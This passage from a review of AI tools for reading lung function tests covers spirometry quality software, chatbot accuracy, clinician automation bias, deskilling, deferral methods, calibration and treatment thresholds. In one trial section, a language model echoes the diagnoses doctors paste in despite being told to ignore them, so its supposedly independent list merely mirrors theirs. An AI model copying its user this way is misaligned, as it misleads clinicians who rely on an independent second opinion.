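Better evidence of practical value comes from China. In *Deep learning for spirometry quality assurance with spirometric indices and curves*, Wang and colleagues describe a system they built that grades blows and warns staff about faults. Alobaidi reports that after general practitioners began using it, the monthly share of good-quality tests rose by about 21% for FEV1 and 36% for FVC. Practice and extra attention may have contributed, but unlike software that only reads finished results, a program that prompts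 staff to repeat a bad blow can improve the test itself.

### Two programs, one set of blows

Most spirometers already have software that grades each test, and it may be too lenient. In *Feasibility of using an automated quality control algorithm for spirometry*, Bowerman, Yabar and colleagues (2025) used ArtiQ's quality software to check 21,795 test sessions from a large Canadian study of ageing. It passed 69.2% of them for both FEV1 and FVC. The spirometer's own software had passed 94.7%, according to Alobaidi, so the two programs differed on at least 5,500 sessions.

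The ArtiQ program rejected 25,598 of the 67,908 blows, and 87.8% of the rejected blows failed the criteria for how a blow should end. Stopping too early can hide obstruction. For example, a patient with an FEV1 of 2.0 litres who would blow out 3.2 litres in total has a ratio of 0.63. If he stops at 2.6 litres, the ratio is 0.77, and his obstructed lungs look normal or slightly small.

When Bowerman and colleagues used the ArtiQ grades, a smaller share of people had an FEV1 or FVC below the lower limit of normal. This may be because bad blows had made some healthy people look ill. But people with lung disease may also find it harder to produce a good blow, in which case stricter grading removes some of the sickest people from the data.

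The comparison shows that the two programs disagree, but not which one is right. Two of the paper's co-authors, Cuyvers and Desbordes, have worked for ArtiQ, and the company benefits if its software looks stricter than the one built into the spirometer. Still, for a clinic, the result means a "pass" from the spirometer is weak evidence of a good test.

### Whether poor tests mislead the software

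Sunjaya and colleagues asked three experienced respiratory physiologists to grade the quality of a random 200 of the London tests. Only 50 had both a good FEV1 and a good FVC. The software was right in 61.7% of the tests with a good FEV1 and 46.2% of those with a poor one. The researchers concluded that it might be safer for the software to give a suggestion only when the FEV1 is good.

As with ethnicity, though, the mix of diseases explains the difference. Of the 107 patients with a good FEV1, 63 had COPD, compared with 27 of the 93 with a poor one. The software recognised COPD about equally well in both groups (83% and 81% of cases). Among patients without COPD, it was right for 32% in each group (14 of 44 with a good FEV1 and 21 of 66 with a poor one).

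The overall score was also similar for good and poor FVC tests, at 54.0% and 54.7%. The samples are small, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. But the results don't support the proposed restriction, which would have withheld a suggestion from 93 of the 200 patients, including 43 for whom the software was right.

Test quality still matters, because the software learned partly from FEV1, FVC and their ratio, and a bad blow changes all three. In this sample, the software was right for only about a third of the patients without COPD even when the FEV1 measurement was of good quality, so a bad test could not lower its accuracy much further.

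### General chatbots

In *Large language models in spirometry interpretation*, Özkan, Unat and colleagues (2026) tested how well general chatbots read images of spirometry reports. They randomly selected 500 reports from a university hospital in Izmir, Turkey, and removed the spirometer's automatic interpretation. In February 2026, they gave the images to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, starting a new conversation for each report. The models received the numbers, z-scores and curves, but no information about symptoms. Three pulmonologists read the same reports and agreed on the correct interpretations.

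Both models extracted every number correctly, but they were much less reliable at deciding whether a test was good enough to interpret. The pulmonologists accepted 75.6% of the tests, while the models accepted between 91% and 94%. GPT-5.2 at first accepted 464 tests and the pulmonologists accepted 378, so it must have accepted at least 86 of the 122 tests that the pulmonologists rejected. Gemini accepted at least 94 of them.

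The researchers then compared the patterns in the 362 tests that everyone had accepted. They ran each model with a basic instruction, and again after giving it the rules of the 2022 standard and 200 worked examples.

| Measure | GPT-5.2, basic | GPT-5.2, with rules and examples | Gemini 3 Pro, basic | Gemini 3 Pro, with rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests accepted as interpretable | 92.8% | 91.0% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
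| Patterns right | 72.1% | 74.0% | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| Normal patterns found | 79.8% | 79.8% | 89.1% | 95.6% |
| Obstructive patterns found | 60.0% | 63.6% | 32.7% | 19.1% |
| Restrictive patterns found | 82.8% | 87.9% | 86.2% | 93.1% |

Calling every test normal would have been right 50.6% of the time, so an accuracy of 70% to 74% is modest. The rules and examples barely helped GPT-5.2. They made Gemini better at recognising normal and restrictive patterns but worse at recognising obstruction, so its overall accuracy did not change. With them, Gemini recognised only 21 of the 110 obstructive tests and called 47 mixed and 35 restrictive.

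This may not be entirely due to the models. Without TLC, the label "mixed" is partly a guess. The pulmonologists also seem to have gone beyond the written rule for obstruction. Only a quarter of the 500 patients, about 124 people, had a ratio with a z-score below −1.12, so even fewer can have been below the limit of −1.645. Yet the pulmonologists called 121 of the 362 accepted tests obstructive or mixed. They probably also used the shape of the curve, and a model that followed the rule exactly would have disagreed with them on some tests.

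For comparison, the rule-based program of Ayed and colleagues agreed with experts on 97.8% of patterns, though it had the easier task because it received TLC results. Once a chatbot has read the numbers correctly, naming the pattern mostly means comparing a few of them with their limits, which ordinary software does without mistakes.

A second study found similar weaknesses in a newer model. In *Accuracy and reproducibility of a large language model in assessing spirometry test*, Al-Otaibi, Alahmadi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 chapters from a standard textbook and 150 tests from two hospitals in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia. The model chose between six categories, including "uninterpretable", and matched the clinicians in 61% of tests. It found 7 of the 26 obstructive patterns, 23 of 32 restrictive ones and 52 of 72 normal ones.

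GPT-5.5 agreed with a senior respiratory therapist on whether a test was acceptable for 87% of 150 tests. The therapist had accepted 132 of them, so a program that accepted every test would have scored 88%. The model's accuracy on individual faults was 93% to 95%, which was high because each fault was rare. It missed 6 of the 8 bad starts, 9 of the 17 blows that were too short and 10 of the 19 that ended badly.

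GPT-5.5 also changed its answers when the researchers gave it each test three times with the same instructions. Any two rounds gave the same category for 61% to 79% of tests. The model is therefore less consistent than other software. A clinic could ask several times and take the most common answer, but that would not correct an error the model makes consistently.

Özkan and colleagues compared patterns only in tests that all readers had accepted, which probably left out the hardest ones and made the models look more accurate. Al-Otaibi and colleagues relied on one clinician's routine reading of each test, and that clinician may have known more about the patient than the report showed. Only 3 of their 150 patients smoked, so the sample included few of the people doctors most often check for COPD.

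OpenAI and Google have released newer models since these tests, so the scores may already be out of date. Neither study tested whether a chatbot could name the disease behind the pattern. A clinic that wants to use a newer model would need to check it on the clinic's own reports, including poorly performed blows and patients with airway obstruction, because the overall scores in both studies did not show how often the models missed these.

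## Whether doctors notice when the software is wrong

NICE's condition that a professional makes the final diagnosis protects patients only if professionals catch the software's errors. The most direct evidence from lung function testing comes from only 18 cases, the ones the software got wrong in the Leuven experiment. The pulmonologists did slightly worse on those cases with its help than without it. Larger studies have tested doctors reading skin photographs, X-rays, tissue slides and written cases.

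### Two ways to fail

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure doctors' responses to software advice, calls following wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance. To count both, researchers usually need to record what the doctor thought before seeing the advice.

In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025), 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years of experience classified 24 sets of skin images as benign or malignant, then answered again with AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong.

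| Situation | Readings | Doctor ended with the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong at first, AI right | 1,384 | 139 (10%) |
| Doctor right at first, AI wrong | 569 | 487 (86%) |

These dermatologists handled wrong advice well, giving up a right answer in only 82 of 569 cases. But they also turned down 1,245 corrections and accepted only 139. Their net gain was 139 − 82 = 57 right answers in about 5,350 readings, which is the one-percentage-point improvement that Küper and colleagues report.

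Many studies count only one of the two failures, accepting wrong advice or rejecting correct advice. In a wound-care experiment with 210 participants, Kücking measured automation bias as the rate of agreement with wrong recommendations, which does not capture the harm of rejecting correct ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was right, so it could not show the harm of trusting wrong advice.

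Doctors in other fields also reject correct AI advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. The GPs in the six Belgian practices probably both accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice, judging by how often they agreed with the software and with the pulmonologists.

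### Following wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography experiment in Cologne that tested for automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

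| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures let us check whether the doctors met the condition for adding accuracy. The suggestions were right in 28 of the 40 cases, or 70%. With them, the inexperienced radiologists would have scored about 62% (0.7 × 79.7 + 0.3 × 19.8), the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%. Only the very experienced group did at least as well as the suggestions alone, and its lead of about one point is too small to mean much.

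The experiment probably exaggerates what happens in a clinic, because the AI was fake, it was wrong far more often than real mammography software, and no patient's care depended on the answers. But lung function software does make errors this often; ArtiQ.Spiro was wrong for 36% of the London patients.

Doctors can also make mistakes when software fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten NHS breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of mammograms with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. In lung function testing, the equivalent of a missing prompt is a "normal" label, which was usually wrong for the London patients.

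Some studies report far lower rates of automation bias, partly because they divide by the total number of assessments. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells on a slide, and wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 assessments, or 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, so 7% understates how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgement. By the same method, the dermatologists' rate would be 82 in about 5,350, or 1.5%, rather than 14%. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that pathologists adopted an AI error in 0.2% of readings, a figure that also depends on how rarely the AI erred.

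In the tumour-cell study, wrong advice led pathologists to change 38 correct judgements to wrong ones, while correct advice led them to fix 29 mistakes. Time pressure did not make them follow wrong advice more often, but when they followed it under time pressure, their answers were further from the truth. That is a concern for a GP with ten minutes per patient.

Even a doctor who reads a test correctly may act on wrong advice from the software. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast imaging simulation, trainee radiologists who had scored the image correctly still changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of cases. A GP could similarly recognise a normal pattern on a lung function test but still prescribe an inhaler because the software's report suggests COPD.

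Experience seems to make doctors less likely to follow wrong AI advice (automation bias), but its effect on how often they reject correct advice is less clear. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points among all participants and by 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by about 13 points in both groups. Küper and colleagues found that more experienced dermatologists used the AI's advice less. But in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, the most experienced doctors were less likely than students to follow wrong advice or to stick to their own errors.

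Most users of ArtiQ.Spiro would be GPs and nurses, so the findings about dermatologists may not apply well to them. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot in which most participants were nurses, found that participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

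Wrong advice from people also misleads doctors. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether it was attributed to an AI system or to a human expert. A GP who rings a chest clinic instead of consulting software may be just as unlikely to question a mistaken answer.

### Whether explanations help

Developers often argue that a doctor who sees the reasons for a suggestion will notice when the reasons are bad. The best-known test of this claim is a 2023 trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Hospital clinicians in 13 US states read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were as causes. According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians saw the AI's predictions with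 explanations and 231 saw them without. Three of the predictions each clinician saw were systematically biased.

Without AI, the clinicians were right in 73% of their assessments, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. Patient Safety Learning, a British charity, reports that their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw standard predictions with explanations and fell by 11.3 points when they saw biased predictions. Explanations did not undo that loss. At these rates, clinicians would be less accurate with AI than without it if the AI were biased in more than about 28% of cases, the point at which the gain (0.72 × 4.4) and the loss (0.28 × 11.3) are both about 3.2 points.

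Later studies have mostly agreed that explanations do little to expose errors. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced its prediction. The gain from adding the highlighting was too small to distinguish from chance.

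Explanations of an AI's advice can raise overall accuracy without helping people notice when the advice is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, written explanations raised the share of participants who accepted correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, 40.0% overrode it without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations made the advice more persuasive, which improved accuracy only because the advice was usually right.

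*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites dermatology experiments in which explanations, including some written by language models, increased automation bias among lay people, while experienced primary care physicians were better at resisting wrong advice.

None of these experiments tested a chart of lung function results. A neurosurgeon can see that the software used one part of a scan, but not why that part mattered. A doctor reading lung function tests can check a low DLCO against the report. Whether this advantage helps in practice is unknown.

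### What a list of measurements can show

A chart of Shapley values lists the measurements that most influenced a suggestion, so it can reveal that the suggestion rests on a value the doctor has reason to doubt. Suppose the software suggests disease of the lung's blood vessels for a 45-year-old woman, and the longest bar is a DLCO of 62% of predicted. Her doctor knows that she is anaemic, with a haemoglobin of 8 grams per decilitre, and that the laboratory did not adjust for it. A standard correction for women multiplies DLCO by (9.38 + Hb) / (1.7 × Hb), where Hb is the haemoglobin:

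62% × (9.38 + 8) / (1.7 × 8) = 79%

Most of the apparent fault in her lungs disappears, and the doctor can rerun the software with the corrected value. A chart can expose other bad inputs, such as 40 pack-years for someone who never smoked, or an FVC from a blow that ended too early.

A chart showing the reasons for the software's suggestion can expose a systematic error in the model. ArtiQ.Spiro, for example, tends to miss COPD in people who have never smoked. If the chart listed "never smoked" as a main reason for suggesting asthma instead, a doctor who knew that the patient had spent years cooking over a wood fire could discount that reason.

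But a chart explaining the software's diagnosis cannot reveal a disease that the test does not show. A man with asthma who has the test on a good day may have a normal ratio, FEV1 and FVC. The software classifies him as healthy, and the chart lists these three results as the reasons. The results are accurate, so nothing in the chart alerts the doctor to the error. For a patient with heart failure and a low FVC, the chart may list the low FVC as evidence for ILD, and that measurement is also accurate. Only the patient's history, an examination or another test would reveal these errors.

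Even the list may be unreliable. Sánchez points out that explanations computed after a prediction are approximations. They can change with small changes in the input, and different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

Sánchez also suggests that AI has helped most where clinicians can easily check its output. An endoscopist can look again at a spot the software flagged, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Lung function software produces both kinds of output. A doctor can check a pattern in seconds by comparing the ratio with its limit, but checking a suggestion of ILD may require a scan.

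### Who reads first

A clinic can show doctors the software's report before or after they read the test themselves. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in a trial of 70 doctors, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Doctors who saw a language model's opinion first scored slightly higher overall than those who saw it second, but the difference could be due to chance.

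The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, where doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. Among doctors who saw the AI second, scores on these decisions rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Fourteen of the 43 doctors in this group never questioned the model or discussed the case with it, yet all 14 changed some of their answers after reading its output.

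When doctors read the case first, the model unexpectedly often copied their diagnoses. These doctors pasted their answers into the chat, and in 48% of a sample of cases, all three of their diagnoses then appeared in the model's list, which was meant to be independent. Everett and colleagues had told the model to ignore the doctor's answers. When the model went first, all three diagnoses matched in 3% of cases. A random forest like the Leuven model can't copy the doctor in this way because it receives only measurements and patient details.

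The trial doesn't show which order is better at catching errors, because the researchers did not plant any. It also used GPT-4 and six written cases. In lung function testing, the case for having doctors read first is partly practical, because without a record of the doctor's first opinion, a clinic cannot tell whether the software corrected or misled the doctor. The extra time was modest. Doctors who read first took 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds longer among those who followed the instructions.

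### Loss of skill

A doctor who relies on software for years may become worse at checking it. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 to 22.4% of 648. The confidence interval for this six-point fall is 1.6 to 10.5 points.

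The fall may have other causes. The centres' caseload almost doubled in the second period, mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from the waiting list. Detection fell most at centres that started with high rates, which could partly be a return to their usual level after an unusually good period. Colonoscopies done with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. If the only change had been that doctors became less skilled at working without AI, the rate with AI should not have dropped. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects detection.

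Two other studies did not find a loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
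| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found that neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp, compared with a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma in Poland. The results for the inexperienced doctors are weaker evidence, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

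In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years with AI in half of its rooms. Adenoma detection in the other rooms did not decline. The doctors worked in both kinds of room throughout, so they kept practising without AI. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the team notes that studies of lost skill differ too much in length, patients and methods for firm conclusions.

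These results apply only loosely to lung function tests. Finding a polyp takes constant attention to moving video, while a doctor reading spirometry can look at the same page as long as needed. Primary care clinicians also have less skill to lose. Without the software, those in SPIRO-AID scored only ten points more than someone who answered "COPD" every time. Even if they lost half of that advantage, they would still do better with the software than they used to without it, as long as it remained available and about as accurate.

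Losing skill would matter more among pulmonologists, because they have more to lose and because GPs send them the patients whom neither the GP nor the software can sort out. New staff are also at risk, since they may never learn to read the tests. The inexperienced Norwegian endoscopists found more polyps with AI but did not clearly keep the gain afterwards, so using the software does not replace teaching.

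### Training and feedback

Training alone does not reliably protect doctors from software errors, although supporters of a human check can object that the studies above tested doctors with little preparation. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had each taken a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model if they wished. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to receive model advice with serious errors planted in three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the rest. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

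More specific preparation might work better than a general course. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping people form accurate expectations of how a system performs. For ArtiQ.Spiro, a GP would need separate figures for each disease and for healthy people, because its accuracy differs greatly between these groups and an overall figure would not show this.

Doctors could learn the same thing from feedback on their own patients' outcomes, but the value of such feedback here is largely untested. Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often clinicians override software and regularly test their unaided skill. He labels this as his own proposal, which needs a trial. A single practice would see too few disagreements to learn quickly. The nurse and GP in Sunderland disagreed with the software about only five patients in five months, so practices would have to pool their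 cases. They would also have to send a specialist a random sample of the cases where the doctor and the software agreed, because a mistake that both make never shows up as a disagreement.

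## When to accept, question or override the software

A clinic can accept the software's suggestion where the software is nearly always right, and spend the doctor's time on the other patients. The two groups are hard to tell apart before anyone knows the diagnosis. Computer scientists have two methods for this, selective prediction and learning to defer, and have tested them mainly on scans and written cases.

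### Two ways to divide the work

In selective prediction, the software gives an answer only when the probability of its preferred diagnosis, p, reaches a threshold, t:

answer if p ≥ t, otherwise refer

With a threshold of 60%, the software would answer for a patient with a 72% probability of COPD and refer the 34-year-old man whose probability was 38.5%. A higher threshold makes the answers more accurate but leaves more cases for people. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026), a model that answered every case in a set of hospital records was right in 35% of them. At a threshold of 0.4, it answered 23% of cases and was right in 64% of those. At 0.8, it was right in 93% but answered only 3%, which would save a hospital very little work. Lung function software may do better, since most of the Leuven model's errors in 2019 were diagnoses it had given a low probability.

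Selective prediction takes no account of how good the clinician is. Learning to defer does. Developers train a second model on past cases that both the software and clinicians have read, and it estimates which of them is more likely to be right about a new case. It refers the case if:

P(clinician right) − c > P(software right)

Referring a patient is worth the clinician's time only if it should prevent more than c errors on average. If c is 0.05, the clinic refers 100 patients only when that should prevent more than five errors. Suppose the software has a 45% chance of being right about a patient and the GP has a 40% chance. Selective prediction with a 60% threshold would hand the patient to the GP, who would probably do worse. Learning to defer would keep the software's answer, or send the patient to a specialist with a 70% chance of being right.

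Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) tested models that choose whether the AI or a radiologist should make each decision in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI. The AI alone was right in 92.0% of its decisions about individual findings, radiologists alone in 91.9%, and radiologists with AI in 92.3%. A model that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. When it could also choose a radiologist with AI, accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38% of decisions going to radiologists.

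That is a large gain from three readers who were within half a point of each other, and the result needs repeating. The researchers used few X-rays and merged the radiologists' answers into one average reader. They also found gains on two larger sets of X-rays, but had to simulate the AI-assisted readings for those. The best version did just as well without the image when given only the finding in question, so it had mostly learned which reader to trust for each finding. A clinic could write a similar rule by hand for lung function tests, for example by trusting the software more on COPD than on asthma.

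### What happens in practice

Much larger trials in breast screening have tested similar ways of dividing the work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI decided whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the usual two readers, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports a Spanish trial in which AI alone read the low-risk scans. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6% and cancer detection rose by 15.2%, but the number of women called back for more tests rose by 14.8%, more than the trial's design allowed.

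A review of chest X-ray programs, *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, found that the programs handled an average of 42.3% of X-rays on their own, with a sensitivity of 97.8%.

These results do not transfer easily to breathing tests. Screening checks for one disease in women who nearly all turn out to be healthy, so the software can save work by clearing normal scans. Patients who have lung function tests usually have symptoms, and ArtiQ.Spiro often misreads tests from healthy people and is often wrong when it labels a test normal. A clinic that wanted to leave some readings to the software would do better to start with clear cases of COPD. This is an inference from the London results. The lung function trials did not test it, since in both the Leuven experiment and SPIRO-AID the doctors with software saw a suggestion for every patient.

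Most simulations of selective prediction also assume that a doctor who gets no suggestion behaves like a doctor who has no software. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 American hospital clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. The table shows how they did on conditions where the AI's prediction was wrong or was one of a few correct ones that the researchers also withheld.

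| Measure | No AI | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them. They had confirmed beforehand that they understood this was not an opinion about the patient, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the disease was absent. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare these groups reliably. A lung function program that withholds a suggestion should therefore state that it has not ruled out any disease, though whether this wording would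 help is untested.

### A hundred tests

A clinic could gain by dividing the work. In an invented example, the software gives a high probability for 60 of 100 tests and a lower one for the other 40.

| Group | Tests | Software right | Specialist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | 60 | 92%, or 55.2 tests | Does not read them |
| Lower probability | 40 | 55%, or 22.0 tests | 70%, or 28.0 tests |

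Of 100 tests, the software alone gets about 77 right (55.2 + 22.0). If the specialist reads only the 40 uncertain tests instead of all 100, the total rises by six to about 83 (55.2 + 28.0).

The gain depends on who reads the tests of the 40 patients on whom the software abstains. A reader who is right in 50% of them gets 20 right, and the total falls to about 75, which is worse than the software alone. The reader has to beat the software's 55% on these patients. Being told that the software has abstained could also affect the specialist. If it lowered accuracy by seven points, as it did on average in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the specialist would get 25.2 right and the total would be about 80, halving the gain.

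Pulmonologists may score below 70% on difficult patients, because the European pulmonologists who scored about 70% unaided in the Leuven experiment were also given easy cases. In London, Sunjaya and colleagues found that the software was right for 70% of the patients on whom two pulmonologists agreed immediately, but for only 24% of the 125 on whom they agreed after discussion. Many of those patients had more than one lung disease. Patients who are hard for the software are often hard for experts too, so a referral will help most if it includes a scan or another test as well as a second reader.

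### Whether the probabilities can be trusted

The example works only if the software is right as often as its probabilities imply. If the 60 high-probability suggestions were right 75% of the time instead of 92%, 15 wrong diagnoses would go unchecked, rather than the roughly five the clinic expected.

A program is well calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies, so that about 70 of every 100 patients to whom it gives a 70% probability of COPD have COPD. A program can rank patients correctly without being well calibrated. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave a model's AUROC unchanged. ArtiQ.Spiro's AUROC of 0.914 for COPD in London therefore shows that it ranks patients well, but not whether its probabilities are well calibrated.

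A clinic or the software's maker can check calibration in four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent patients, including those for whom the software gave a high probability, and have specialists settle each diagnosis from the full notes.
2. For each disease, group the patients by the probability that the software gave it, such as 0–20%, 20–40% and so on.
3. Compare the average probability in each group with the share of patients who had the disease. A graph of these pairs is a calibration plot, and a well-calibrated program's points lie close to the diagonal.
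4. Add up the probabilities to get the expected number of cases, and divide the observed number by it.

Suppose the software gives 50 patients an average COPD probability of 70%, so 35 cases are expected. If only 25 have COPD, the ratio of observed to expected cases is 25 / 35, or 0.71, so the probabilities are too high. The 95% confidence interval for 25 out of 50 is about 36% to 64%, which is entirely below 70%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

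The software's calibration has to be checked separately for each disease. A study cited in *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) found that letting a model abstain harmed patients with under-represented conditions, even when its average calibration looked good. A single practice would see too few cases of interstitial lung disease (ILD) to check the software's probabilities for it, so practices would have to pool their results or rely on the software's maker.

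ArtiQ.Spiro particularly needs checking because its developers balanced common and rare categories when they adapted it for primary care. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* found that balancing the data made logistic regression, a simpler kind of model, greatly overestimate the probability of the rarer outcome. ArtiQ.Spiro uses decision trees, so the same fault is likely but not proven. Sunjaya and colleagues measured ArtiQ.Spiro's sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and AUROC, none of which tests calibration directly.

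A different mix of patients can also make good probabilities wrong. Suppose 15% of the patients in a program's training data had ILD, but only 1% of the people tested in a general practice do. If the disease looks the same in both places, the odds should be adjusted by the ratio of the two starting odds. A 60% probability is odds of 1.5, so:

1.5 × (0.01 / 0.99) / (0.15 / 0.85) = 0.086

Odds of 0.086 mean that the suggestion would be right about 8% of the time in the practice, whereas the same suggestion would be right more than half the time in a hospital like the one that supplied the data.

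Calibration can change after a clinic installs the software. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when NHS services ran Google's mammography AI on 9,266 live cases, without using its answers, the data differed enough from earlier data that the threshold had to change. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026), on software that suggests epilepsy drugs, recommends choosing the threshold and deciding who reviews referred cases before use, then checking the threshold as the mix of patients changes. A lung function clinic should also repeat the check when it changes its reference equations or installs a new version of the software.

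### How high a probability justifies treatment

Even when a probability is well calibrated, the right decision also depends on how much harm each mistake would cause. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out a rule for making this decision in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains its assumptions.

Let B be the benefit of treating someone who has the disease, compared with leaving them untreated. Let H be the harm of treating someone who does not have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment brings an average benefit of p × B and an average harm of (1 − p) × H. The benefit is larger when:

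p > H / (H + B)

Suppose an inhaler does four times as much good for a patient with COPD as it does harm to a patient without it. If the harm (H) is 1, the benefit (B) is 4, and the threshold for treatment is 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. Among 100 patients who each have a 30% probability of COPD, treating everyone brings 30 × 4 = 120 units of benefit and 70 × 1 = 70 units of harm. At a 10% probability, the benefit is 40 and the harm is 90, so the doctor should not treat.

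These values are invented, and real ones are open to dispute. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that helps surgeons decide how extensively to operate on ovarian tumours, for which clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5% to 40%. Patients' values differ too. If someone minds the inhaler's side effects twice as much, H is 2 and the threshold rises to 2 / (2 + 4), or 33%. With a 30% probability of COPD, that patient should decline the inhaler, although a patient with the original values should accept it.

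The same formula works for other actions. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the idea of a threshold to referring a patient to a higher level of care. An unnecessary scan usually does less harm than unnecessary treatment, so a lower probability can justify it. Suppose that scanning someone with ILD does 30 times as much good as scanning someone without it does harm, and that treating ILD does only twice as much good as treating a person without it does harm, because the drugs can have serious side effects. The thresholds are then:

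| Action | H | B | Threshold | Average result for 100 patients with an 8% probability of ILD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 1 | 30 | 3% | 8 × 30 − 92 × 1 = 148 units of benefit |
| Treat | 1 | 2 | 33% | 8 × 2 − 92 × 1 = 76 units of harm |

If the software suggests ILD and the true probability is 8%, a scan is justified but treatment is not. Writing ILD in the patient's record is not justified either, because a false label can harm the patient for years. The doctor can often do a cheaper test before the scan, such as repeat spirometry or a DLCO measurement.

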